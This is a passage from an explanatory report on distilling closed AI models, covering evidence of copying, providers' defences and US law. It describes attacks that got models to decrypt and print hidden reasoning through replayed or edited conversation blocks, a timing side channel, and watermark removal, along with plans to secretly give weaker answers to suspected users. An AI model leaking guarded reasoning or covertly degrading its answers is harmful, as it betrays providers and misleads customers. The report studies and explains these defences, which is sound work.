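| Kimi K3, other subjects | 0.203 | 0.289 |
| Inkling, science and maths | 0.205 | 0.217 |
| Inkling, other subjects | 0.239 | 0.241 |

Kimi K3 moved towards Claude on 29 of the 30 questions. When the team gave Kimi K3 an opening from Inkling, and Inkling an opening from Kimi K3, neither model moved significantly towards the other. Kimi K3 therefore doesn't adopt the style of just any opening it receives.

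The second test compared reasoning style on 90 maths and programming problems, with each model given only four words of Claude's trace as an opening. A classifier's score measured how well it distinguished each model's traces from Claude's, where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing. The score fell from 0.99 to 0.94 for Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and from 0.99 to 0.97 for Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 also picked up some of Claude's habitual phrases, such as variations on "let me think about". Inkling and DeepSeek-V3.1 didn't show a similar shift towards Claude. The shifts are real but small, and the classifier could still easily tell GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 from Claude.

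One control makes Kimi K3's result harder to interpret. An opening from Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model, lowered Kimi K3's score against Claude to 0.96, a slightly larger drop than Claude's own opening caused. It also cut Kimi K3's median trace from 5,700 tokens to 3,500, while Claude's opening cut it to 2,500. Some of the change must therefore come from how Kimi K3 responds to unfamiliar openings in general.

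The team also checked whether the models could reproduce Claude's reasoning word for word. If a model has probability p of writing a given passage, the chance that the passage appears at least once in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Kimi K3 would need around 10 billion attempts to reproduce a 16-token passage. This rules out practical memorisation of those passages, but it doesn't clear Moonshot, because the researchers had generated the traces themselves and these exact texts were unlikely to be in anybody's training data.

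This similarity shows that a model can reproduce Claude's habits with little prompting, but not where it learned them. Training on Claude's hidden traces would explain it, but so might training on Claude's visible answers, on conversations that users had posted online, or on the output of another model that had learned from Claude. The GLM-5.2 result is consistent with the US agencies' later allegation against Z.AI but can't confirm it. A lack of similarity doesn't prove innocence either, because a developer can rewrite traces before training on them. DeepSeek-V3.1 came out before Opus 4.8, so if it learned from Claude at all, it learned from earlier Claude models.

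Panfilov and colleagues don't claim to have established distillation. They had few reasoning traces and couldn't collect more because the providers had already fixed the vulnerability. They also lacked an earlier version of the student model, which one published method for identifying a student's teacher requires for comparison. The Indian Express reports that the researchers said Chinese developers may have used the same technique to obtain reasoning. The experiments don't test this because they measure how a model writes, not how its developer got the training data.

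### Green's warning and the first replies

The cryptographer Matthew Green had published the underlying weakness on 29 May in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026). He came across it when an error message mentioned a signature in Claude's reasoning. He found that OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted encrypted reasoning blocks from other conversations and accounts, and inferred that each company probably used one global key for all its customers. In his clearest demonstration, a model reasoned about a social security number in one session, and the same number appeared in a session on a different account.

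But Green mostly couldn't make the models reveal what was in a block, and he hoped someone else would find a way. He reported his results to both companies before publishing. OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce them, and his scripts reached the company too late. Anthropic saw no security implications but said it might add a warning to its documentation. Green thought Anthropic's decision was reasonable given the evidence he had, but he still urged both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts.

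Panfilov and colleagues ran their tests in early July and reported the results to the providers before publishing in August. This time every provider acknowledged the problem, and the attacks stopped working. According to the researchers' summary for Snyk, the providers largely fixed the flaw by checking blocks more strictly, for example by tying each block to the conversation and model that produced it. The Indian Express quoted an Anthropic spokesperson as describing "short-term mitigations", so the company may not have considered its first fix final.

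Green had also found a leak that better encryption can't stop. Suppose an application's instructions contain a secret bit, and a user asks the model to do a long calculation if the bit is 1 and a short one if it is 0, but give the same visible answer either way. The length of the reasoning and the response time then both reveal the bit. Green tested this on the eight bits of one byte, with ten trials for each. The method needs no access to the reasoning text, but it is slow, and Green recovered only a secret he had planted himself.

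### Tying a block to its context

The providers could store the reasoning themselves and give the customer a random identifier instead of a block. They would have to pay for the storage and run a more complicated API, and customers who want no data retained might object. Panfilov and colleagues say this design would rule out replay attacks, but it would do so only if the server also checked who was using an identifier and where. Otherwise, an attacker could attach the identifier to a different request as easily as a block.

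Alternatively, the provider can keep the blocks and put their context into the associated data. Adding the user's identity is the easiest change and needs no storage. It stops strangers from decoding published blocks or planting their own, but it doesn't stop a copier who collects reasoning through their own account. Tying each block to one model stops a weaker model from reading a stronger one's reasoning, but a customer who switches to a cheaper model halfway through a task loses the earlier reasoning.

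Tying a block to its conversation is harder, because customers legitimately copy conversations to try different continuations, and agents drop old material when a conversation gets too long. Panfilov and colleagues propose a chain of hashes, which are short fingerprints of a text. Leaving out the random values they add for security, the label on each new block would be:

label(n + 1) = H(user, session, H(block n))

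where H is the function that computes the fingerprint. The provider would accept a block only after the one that preceded it in the same session. Deleting a block from the middle would break the chain, so they suggest arranging the fingerprints in a tree that lets the provider check the parts that remain. An attacker could still replay a whole conversation in its original order, but would need all of it instead of a single block.

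None of this protects blocks that are already public. For those, the provider has to retire the old keys, which also prevents customers from resuming old sessions. Panfilov and colleagues suggest a transition period in which customers can have their stored blocks reissued after proving that the sessions are theirs.

They also question whether providers should encrypt the reasoning of older models, since encryption leaves users with only a summary to check. Their evidence on the accuracy of these summaries is mixed. In 9 of 18 decoded Claude traces for competition problems, the answer appeared before any working, and the summary showed this in 8 of those 9. Other summaries presented a guess as a definite statement, and one summary of GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning left out the mathematics altogether.

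Even a block that works only in its original conversation reaches the model as plain text. A customer can ask the model to repeat its reasoning, and only the model's training to refuse and the provider's filters can prevent it from doing so.

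## Defences against distillation

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI changed how their APIs handle hidden reasoning, after researchers showed that customers could get a provider's own models to read that reasoning out. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) appeared on 12 October, and OpenAI described its measures on 20 November. The two companies chose much the same defences, but they measured the results so differently that the figures can't show whose defences work better.

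### Limits on moving and editing reasoning

Anthropic's customer help page *Preserved thinking* describes the main restriction. When a customer's program sends back an encrypted block of reasoning, the API checks that everything before it is the same as when Claude produced the block, including the developer's standing instructions, the list of tools and the earlier messages. If anything has changed, the API returns an error. Anthropic introduced the check because users could get Claude to decrypt and print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block.

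Legitimate programs also edit conversations, for example to shorten them, insert a reminder or add a tool halfway through a task. Customers can set the API to drop the affected blocks instead of returning an error, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that this can use many more output tokens. Anthropic now offers its own summarising function and a way to change tools without rewriting earlier messages, both still in beta.

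Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the only models on which the check applies to every API account. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, accounts created before 31 August 2026 are exempt. Anthropic began with new accounts because it saw the most distillation from them. The exemption spares established customers, but it also makes old accounts more valuable to anyone trying to copy a model, and resellers already trade in accounts.

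Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can read a block only if the account sending it created it or belongs to the same organisation as the account that did. Otherwise the API drops the block and processes the rest of the request. This protects secrets in published sessions and stops copiers from moving collected sessions to new accounts after a ban. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are not listed as having this restriction. Anthropic has also stopped older models with weaker safeguards from reading the reasoning of recent ones, according to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*.

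### Filters, bans and charges for blocked requests

Anthropic screens requests with a two-stage classifier to stop customers from getting Claude's reasoning by asking for it. In such designs, a first filter that needs little compute usually passes suspicious requests to a more thorough second one. KultureGeek reports that the system looks for direct and indirect extraction attempts, including those presented as translation tasks. Teams inside and outside Anthropic attacked the filters, and the company then closed the gaps they found.

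Anthropic calls the result "roughly as robust" as its safeguards against helping with bioweapons, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. This compares two of Anthropic's own systems, so it means little to anyone who hasn't tested either. In October the classifier covered Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1.

Screening single requests isn't enough when a campaign uses thousands of accounts. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI counted 16,000 extraction requests from more than 4,000 users in two days in July 2026. That is about four per user, too few for a limit on individual accounts to catch. Anthropic looks for accounts that send similar prompts, share payment methods or send requests with the same timing. It says it has banned tens of thousands of such accounts, in some cases within two hours of the start of an operation.

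Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude answers. Someone who tries thousands of variations on a prompt now pays for failed attempts as well, but so does a customer whom the filter blocks by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to filters whose error rate it estimates to be below 0.1%.

Earlier rules were more lenient toward blocked customers. Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, from June 2026, describes a credit that lowered the cost of sending a blocked request to another model. The API also identified the classifier that had intervened, so a wrongly blocked customer could name it in a complaint.

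The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the company turned away trillions of tokens of traffic and significant revenue.

### What an error rate of 0.1% means

Anthropic says its classifier has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that is the share of legitimate requests it blocks, the classifier blocks fewer than 1,000 of every million legitimate requests.

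Occasional wrong blocks hardly matter to a person who asks a few questions a day, but they matter more to an agent that makes 200 requests to finish one job. If 0.1% of requests were wrongly blocked at random, the chance of at least one wrong block during the job would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Real errors are unlikely to be random, though. Most customers will never be wrongly blocked, while someone building a tool to examine how Claude reaches its answers may be blocked constantly.

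The proportion of blocked requests that are legitimate depends on how common extraction attempts are, as well as on the error rate. Suppose there are 1,000 extraction attempts alongside the million legitimate requests, and the filter catches 950. At an error rate of 0.1%, it also blocks 1,000 legitimate requests, so slightly more than half of its blocks are mistakes. A provider that banned accounts after one block would ban many ordinary customers, which is a good reason to look for patterns across accounts first.

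### How much less reasoning copiers get

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times quotes the company as saying that the number of reasoning tokens extracted is "10 to 100 times lower", which is the same range. Headlines about a 90 to 99% fall in attacks go beyond Anthropic's claim, because distillers may be making just as many attempts but getting less data from each.

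The figure can include only extraction that Anthropic noticed on its own platform. It would fall just as far if copiers had moved to another provider or started training on ordinary answers. According to KultureGeek, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't yet seen a highly sophisticated and persistent attack on the new system, and no independent auditor has checked the result.

Even a cut of this size may leave a copier with enough traces to train a student model. A campaign that used to collect a million traces would still collect between 10,000 and 100,000. Muennighoff and colleagues improved a student model with 1,000 examples, although DeepSeek used about 600,000 reasoning examples to train the student models it distilled from R1.

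### OpenAI's test

OpenAI introduced its new protections with GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that followed it. Older models can't read reasoning from Astra or Sol. IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展* reports that OpenAI also restricts the reuse of reasoning between organisations.

OpenAI trained the models to recognise and refuse extraction attempts while still explaining their answers when a user has an ordinary reason to ask. According to OKdiario, classifiers check the model's inputs and outputs, including the data it passes to tools. A model can leak its reasoning in a search query or a file as easily as in an answer, and in September OpenAI still listed attacks through tool output as needing further checks. It had also not yet given partner-hosted versions of its models the same protection as its own service.

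OpenAI tested the changes using automated attackers built on six models. The attackers adjusted their attempts according to how the system responded. The table gives their average success rates.

| Reasoning the attackers wanted | GPT-6 Astra, original safeguards | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

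OpenAI emphasises the fall from 54.0% to 0.2%, which means that an attacker needs about 500 attempts for each success instead of two. But attackers can choose their method, and against the new model, targeting the current request works more often, taking about 111 attempts per success. An attacker who always uses the better method therefore needs about 60 times as many attempts as before, not 270 times. If each attempt costs a few cents and each account lasts only a few attempts, that increase may still be enough to make collecting millions of traces impractical.

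An average over six attackers can hide one that does much better than the others, and a real copier would use that one. The test also compares an old model with old safeguards to a new model with new ones, so it doesn't show which change helped most. It measures attempts in OpenAI's own laboratory, whereas Anthropic's figure comes from live traffic and depends on what copiers chose to do. The number of accounts OpenAI acts against each week, thousands to tens of thousands, is closer to Anthropic's figure, but it measures enforcement rather than how much reasoning still gets out.

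Both companies designed and scored their own measurements. Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's count, but they could repeat OpenAI's kind of test, as Panfilov and colleagues did with the earlier flaw, because it needs only customer access and the provider's permission.

### Changing the text to spoil training

A copier who does get hold of reasoning might find it useless if the provider had made it bad training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to do this in *Antidistillation Sampling*. The provider keeps a small model, the proxy, as a stand-in for a student it knows nothing about. For every token i that the teacher could write next, the provider estimates Δᵢ, the amount by which the proxy's error on a set of problems would rise if it trained on that token. It then picks the next token using adjusted scores:

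sᵢ = zᵢ/T + λΔᵢ

Here zᵢ is the token's logit, T is the temperature, and λ sets how much weight the provider gives to harming the student.

Suppose, for the three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, that training on the first would help the proxy (Δ = −1), training on the second would harm it (Δ = 1), and training on the third would make no difference (Δ = 0). With λ and T both equal to 1, the scores become 1, 2 and 0. The probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 24%, 67% and 9%, so the teacher now usually outputs the second token.

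Training the proxy separately on each of 100,000 possible tokens would take far too long. The provider can instead calculate once, in advance, which small change to the proxy's parameters would raise its error fastest, and make a second copy with that change. It then estimates:

Δᵢ ≈ (ln q′ᵢ − ln qᵢ) / ε

where qᵢ is the original proxy's probability for the token, q′ᵢ is the worsened copy's, and ε is the size of the change. If the worsened copy finds a token more likely, training on that token pushes a student in the same bad direction. The provider only has to run two small models alongside the large one.

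Savani and colleagues tested this on maths problems. Students trained on the altered traces did much worse than those trained on ordinary traces from a teacher of similar accuracy. The method worked even though the proxy and the student came from different model families, which matters because a provider can't know which model a copier will train. Raising λ harms the student more but also makes the teacher's own answers less accurate.

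These experiments used small open models with visible reasoning. A provider that hides the reasoning would have to apply the method to answers and summaries, where odd wording is more likely to bother customers. Someone copying the model could also have another model paraphrase the text, which would replace many of the carefully chosen tokens.

*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) presents methods that alter the trace itself. One searches the embedding space for changes that make a proxy student learn as little as possible. This closely resembles data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts someone else's training data, except that here the owner of the text does the corrupting.

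### Watermarks that pass into the student

A watermark may let a provider prove later that someone trained on its model's text, though it does not prevent the training. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes a common design. At each step, a secret key and the preceding token select part of the vocabulary, for example half, as "green", and the provider adds a small amount to the logits of these tokens. Readers do not notice the change, but anyone with the key can count the green tokens and find more than expected by chance.

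Suppose three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, the second and third are green, and the provider adds 1 to each green token's logit. The probabilities change from 67%, 24% and 9% to 42%, 42% and 16%. When one token is almost certain, as often happens in code or calculations, adding 1 changes the probabilities very little, so the watermark is weaker. Code and mathematical reasoning are also among the outputs copiers want most.

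A student trained on watermarked text picks up some of the preference for green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, a test on n tokens, G of them green, uses:

z = (G − n/2) / (√n/2)

A small excess of green tokens can be strong evidence of distillation if the tester collects enough text. If a suspected student writes 52% green tokens, z is 1.3 in a sample of 1,000 tokens, which a model not trained on the watermarked text would reach about one time in ten. In a sample of 10,000, z is 4, which such a model would reach about once in 30,000 tests.

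Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that this works in practice. With access to the student's parameters, they could detect training on watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of the data, with less than one chance in 100,000 of a false alarm. Many of the Chinese models in the dispute are downloadable, so a provider that had watermarked its answers could run such a test on them.

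The loss of quality can be very small. *Scalable Watermarking for Identifying Large Language Model Outputs* (Dathathri et al., Google DeepMind, 2024) compared user ratings for almost 20 million Gemini responses with and without a watermark and found no significant difference. Ratings aren't a test of accuracy, since crowd workers overrated the ChatGPT imitators, but a serious loss would probably have appeared in so many responses.

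However, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* that a student model needs much more text to learn a watermark that barely changes the teacher's output. Students also lost the watermark after further training on ordinary text, which most copied models would get anyway.

Deliberately removing the watermark works even better. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested several methods in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* A copier can work out roughly which tokens the watermark favours and paraphrase the training data to avoid them. Alternatively, the copier can train on the original data and subtract the inherited preference from the student model's token scores as it generates text. Both methods eliminated the watermark, and the subtraction left what the student had learned largely intact. Watermarking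 is therefore most likely to reveal copying when the developer hasn't checked for a watermark.

### Fingerprints and claims of ownership

A fingerprint is a behaviour that identifies a model when its owner tests for it. In *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained 11 models to give a set reply to a secret phrase and reported no effect on normal behaviour.

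This kind of fingerprint helps against someone who steals or relabels the model's files, because the secret reply is stored in the parameters. It does little against distillation through an API, because the copier doesn't know the phrase that triggers the reply and never sends it, so the reply never gets into the student's training data.

A fingerprint that survives distillation has to appear in ordinary output. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026), by several of the researchers behind antidistillation sampling, uses a proxy to choose tokens that will leave the clearest mark in a student rather than damage it. The researchers report stronger detection than with earlier watermarks and only a small loss of answer quality. As with antidistillation sampling, the provider can strengthen the effect by accepting worse answers.

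A positive test would show that the teacher's text had reached the student's training data, but not how it got there. To make the claim convincing, the provider should deposit its secret key with a third party before the suspected copying takes place. Otherwise it could try many keys afterwards and present the one that happened to match.

### Altering answers without telling the customer

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a more aggressive defence in their September advisory. According to Help Net Security, the agencies suggest that providers give suspected distillers less detailed reasoning, vary the style of answers, and reach correct results by inconsistent routes. Providers can also send a suspect's requests to a weaker model without saying so. Once they have confirmed that an operation is malicious, they can secretly alter the answers it receives.

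Secretly degrading answers has an advantage over returning an error message. An operator who sees an error knows that the provider has noticed, and can switch accounts or reword the prompt. If answers keep arriving, the operator may spend weeks and a good deal of money collecting poor data. Finding the bad examples later is also expensive, and suspicion alone might lead the operator to discard good ones.

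Secretly sending suspected distillers' requests to a weaker model harms customers whom the provider suspects by mistake. The signs of distillation that the agencies list include use around the clock and new subscriptions that quickly reach their maximum. A small company that runs an agent overnight to clean up its database could show both. If the provider blocked its requests, the company could complain or buy from someone else. If the provider secretly switched models instead, the company would pay full price for worse work and might blame its own software. Without log-probabilities, it would also have trouble discovering the switch.

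The agencies partly recognise this problem. They advise telling safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, since otherwise they could publish results that describe a weakened version. But a provider can warn only the evaluators it knows about, and a university group that sends thousands of similar prompts through an ordinary account can look very much like a distiller.

Anthropic had already tried hidden safeguards for a related purpose. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June, it announced that the model would give less effective answers to requests for help developing frontier LLMs. It planned to change the prompt or adjust the model without telling the user. Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Fable 5's safeguards against distillation were visible from the start.

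A day later Willison quoted Anthropic's apology, in which the company called the choice of invisible safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Anthropic explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them for weaknesses, while hidden ones can be narrower and ready sooner. It replaced the hidden measures with a visible switch to Opus 4.8. Three months later, the agencies recommended the kind of secrecy Anthropic had abandoned.

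For customers who are only under suspicion, a visible block is better than secretly corrupted answers. It gives a copier some information, but it also lets an innocent customer discover the mistake. The case for secrecy is stronger once the provider has confirmed a campaign, but corrupted answers could still reach a transfer station's other customers, such as people translating letters or fixing bugs.

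The agencies also mention differential privacy, which adds controlled random noise to outputs so that they reveal less about what produced them. The provider doesn't have to identify suspects, but every customer gets less accurate answers.

### Why ordinary answers can still train a student

None of these defences removes the basic problem that a useful answer is also useful training data. When a customer asks for a working program, the code the provider returns can also be used to train a student model. The provider could withhold the part the student model learns from only if the customer had no use for it.

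Providers can hide a model's reasoning to hinder distillation, and many customers can do without it. But Zhang and colleagues reconstructed reasoning from a closed model's visible output and trained student models on it. Providers can hide even less when the model runs as an agent, because the customer's own software runs the tools and must receive every call the model makes, so a copier can record those calls.

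Filters that look for attempts to extract reasoning also have nothing to detect in most of this traffic. Interconnects describes most distillation as rather benign, using a model to process and refine data the developer already has. A developer might have Claude correct a million textbook exercises and then train on the corrected versions. A publisher preparing a new edition would send much the same requests. The developer and the publisher differ in what they do with the answers afterwards, on machines the provider can't see.

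Providers can still make collection slower and more expensive by checking customers' identities, limiting how much each can use, and sharing information about networks of fake accounts. OpenAI already shares such information with other providers. These measures work best against campaigns that need millions of answers, and do little against someone who needs a few thousand good ones and will pay the normal price.

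## What the law says about distillation

A provider can't see what customers do with its answers, but it could sue a competitor it believes has trained on them. In the United States it could try four main claims: breach of contract, unauthorised access to a computer, theft of trade secrets and copyright infringement. Guan writes in *Towards a Balanced Legal Framework of AI Distillation* that distillation "remains largely uncharted by U.S. law". In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) mostly has to argue from rulings about other things, such as a state website and life insurance quotes. He mentions one recent lawsuit that accused a defendant of taking trade secrets by jailbreaking a model, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits.

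### Breach of contract

OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms restrict training competing systems without permission, according to the Reuters report in Khaleej Times. A company that accepts these terms and then trains a rival model on the answers has probably broken its contract. Breach of contract is the simplest of the four claims, but it works only against someone who accepted the terms.

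If a customer posts 100,000 answers online and another company trains on them, the customer may have breached the provider's terms, but the company never agreed to those terms. *License to Distill*, by the investment firm Variant, gives the example of users who sell records of their Claude sessions, perhaps through a browser add-on. Transfer stations raise a similar problem, because the reseller opens the accounts and the company at the end of the chain deals only with the reseller. The provider could argue that the reseller was acting for the company, but it would have to prove the arrangement.

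Even if the customer accepted the terms, the provider must show who acted, under which account, with what intent, and what measurable harm they caused, as Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* points out. Harm may be the hardest to show because the copier often paid for the answers. The provider's loss is then the later sales that went to a cheaper rival, which may have won them for other reasons.

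Guan also raises pre-emption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contract law is state law, so a court might refuse to enforce a promise not to reuse text if it thought the promise amounted to a private copyright. Sarah Tishler, a litigator quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, says a US court would also struggle to address the conduct because so much of it happens abroad.

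### False accounts and evaded bans

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) punishes people who access a computer without authorisation or go beyond the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had searched a database he was allowed to use, but for an improper purpose. It held that liability depends on whether the user was allowed into that part of the system, regardless of their purpose. A customer who trains a model on answers obtained through a valid account has therefore broken the provider's terms but probably hasn't violated the CFAA.

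A provider has a better argument when the distiller used false accounts. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who got past the login on a public state website by entering other people's credentials. The comparison is inexact because those defendants obtained protected records, while a distiller with an invented name usually sees only what any paying customer would see.

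The claim is stronger if the provider has already banned the copier, who then returns under another name. Sokhansanj thinks such evasion could lead to civil or even criminal liability. The provider would still have to connect the new account to the banned one. Anthropic also bans sales to Chinese companies. If its servers reject requests from China, someone who routes them through Singapore is getting around a barrier, but if the ban appears only in the terms, the defendant can rely on *Van Buren*.

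A successful claim would punish the way the copier got in. It wouldn't establish that the developer owned anything in the student model.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A model's parameters can qualify, but distillation uses only answers that the provider sells to anyone with an account. US law also allows reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to find out how it works. False accounts weaken that defence because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret. Even then, the provider must identify a secret that the copier got.

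A provider could argue that millions of answers reveal something that a few don't. *Compulife Software v. Newman* gives this some support. The defendant allegedly collected enough online insurance quotes to obtain a competitively useful part of the database behind them, and the appeals court let the trade-secret claim proceed. Sokhansanj considers that case the outer limit of the theory, partly because it also involved alleged copying of software code. The quotes also came from a database that already existed, whereas a model generates its answers on request.

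Hidden reasoning is a more promising candidate for trade secret protection. Sokhansanj wrote in July 2026 that the case would be different if distillers could obtain full reasoning traces, but that there was no evidence of this. A month later, Panfilov and colleagues published a flaw that had made this possible. Encrypting the traces and training models not to disclose them look like reasonable steps to keep them secret. A defendant would reply that the providers sent the traces to every customer in a form the providers' own models could read. The defendant could add that Anthropic saw no security implications when Green reported the underlying weakness in May.

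The provider would also need to prove that this defendant had obtained the traces. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), OpenAI has linked people associated with Moonshot to part of one extraction campaign, but this link is far from proof of what Moonshot trained on.

### Copyright

Copyright is the weakest claim against distillation. US law protects only works with a human author, and the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone generally don't involve enough human contribution for the output to qualify. Fenwick's *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* reports that the office also rejected the argument that the law should change to stop foreign companies from distilling American models.

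If a user did contribute enough to an output to earn a copyright in it, that copyright wouldn't normally belong to the model's developer. Providers usually transfer any rights in the output to the user, as *You wouldn't steal a car or clone Claude* explains. Developers do have copyright in their software, but a student model contains none of that code.

Developers also have a reason not to argue that training on their models' text is infringement. Media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, and a company that made this argument would be helping the people suing it.

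Patents don't help much either. A patent on a model's architecture covers the internal design, so similar behaviour isn't enough to prove infringement.

### Sanctions and the Entity List

The US government can act against a foreign company without winning any of these arguments in court, usually by adding it to the Commerce Department's Entity List. Listed companies need permission to obtain American goods and technology, and the department usually refuses.

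In April 2026, the House China committee asked for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to be reviewed for the list, and for referrals to the Justice Department, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*. By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing.

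Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent renewed the threat after Moonshot released Kimi K3. On 21 July he said the government was finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, according to *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026). A statistical watermark could be strong evidence of copying, but if Bessent meant only that some models call themselves Claude, the evidence is much weaker. Two days later he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crosses the line into intellectual property theft. Existing law doesn't clearly define when distillation becomes theft.

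American officials also raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu that month. Khaleej Times reports that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against real theft but made no concrete commitments.

As of early December 2026, the United States did not appear to have put any company on the Entity List for distillation. On 23 November the Commerce Department added seven companies to the list, including the data centre operator Megaspeed and a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, in a case about Nvidia chips. Fakti's *Nvidia scandal widens* says the previous additions were in October 2025, months before Anthropic published its accusations.

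Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, was already on the list for other reasons when it distilled GPT and Claude, if the US agencies are right. A listing restricts what American companies may export, but transfer stations will sell model access to almost anyone. Listing may still deter companies that depend on American technology, but Z.AI's case suggests that it does little to prevent distillation directly.

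Restrictions on computing power could hurt more, and they don't require the government to prove that anyone copied a model. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November limits Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in certain overseas data centres. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations told VOA that losing all such access could lengthen the gap between the company's major releases from about six months to more than a year.

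### The bills in Congress

The main bill on distillation is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, H.R. 8283, which Bill Huizenga introduced in the House on 15 April. It would make the government identify foreign organisations that carry out "model extraction attacks" and publish their names. Officials would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but in the bill as introduced, this requirement appears to cover only attacks that take place after the government's first assessment, so the campaigns Anthropic described in February wouldn't trigger it. The president could also freeze attackers' American property, including for attacks that took place before the assessment.

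The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43–0 on 22 April, after shifting most of the State Department's duties under the bill to Commerce, according to *AI Distillation Attacks* by the think tank IAPS. IAPS wants Congress to go further and deem extraction attacks connected to trade-secret theft, which would allow another set of sanctions. Sokhansanj warns that such a rule could spread to private lawsuits and give developers a new property right without a proper debate.

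H.R. 8283 hasn't become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence package. H.R. 8283 isn't one of them. If it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

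The AI Cyber Defense Act, which Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides introduced on 22 October, is much milder than the other bill before Congress, which would punish distillation attacks. The Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop voluntary standards for preventing these attacks. Johnson (2026) explains in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open models.

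### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House China committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. They conclude that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. They cite the September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, but its public version doesn't establish a claim that broad.

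Most of the 12 recommendations concern the use of Chinese models rather than how their developers trained them. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists banning the models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. The report also calls for sharing threat information and imposing costs on "illicit extraction".

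The committees want a national programme to build American open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*, the programme would include "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. This probably means distillation with the owners' permission. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, considers a domestic alternative the report's best idea, because American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token through an API. He finds the report's account of the security risks vague.

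### What a definition would have to separate

One argument against new restrictions is that nearly every AI developer uses distillation. Fedasiuk, who wants sanctions for industrial-scale fraud, argues that banning distillation would be unenforceable and would protect two or three leading developers from everyone else. Sokhansanj adds that those developers have benefited from published research and open-source software, and that letting them stop others from learning from their models would concentrate the industry further.

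H.R. 8283 doesn't ban distillation, but it defines an attack broadly. Using a closed American model to train or improve another model counts as an attack if the user evades access controls, uses false credentials or merely breaks terms that forbid such training. The bill applies to any foreign person who carries out such an attack, wherever they are. A French start-up that used its real name but broke Anthropic's terms by training a chatbot on a few thousand Claude answers could end up on the public list of attackers.

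Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. She would require intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. The table applies both definitions to conduct by a foreign company.

| Conduct | H.R. 8283 as introduced | Maldonado's definition |
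|---|---|---|
| Training with the owner's permission | Not an attack | Not an attack |
| Training on a few thousand answers bought in its own name, against the terms | Attack | Not an attack |
| Training on millions of answers bought in its own name, against the terms | Attack | Not an attack |
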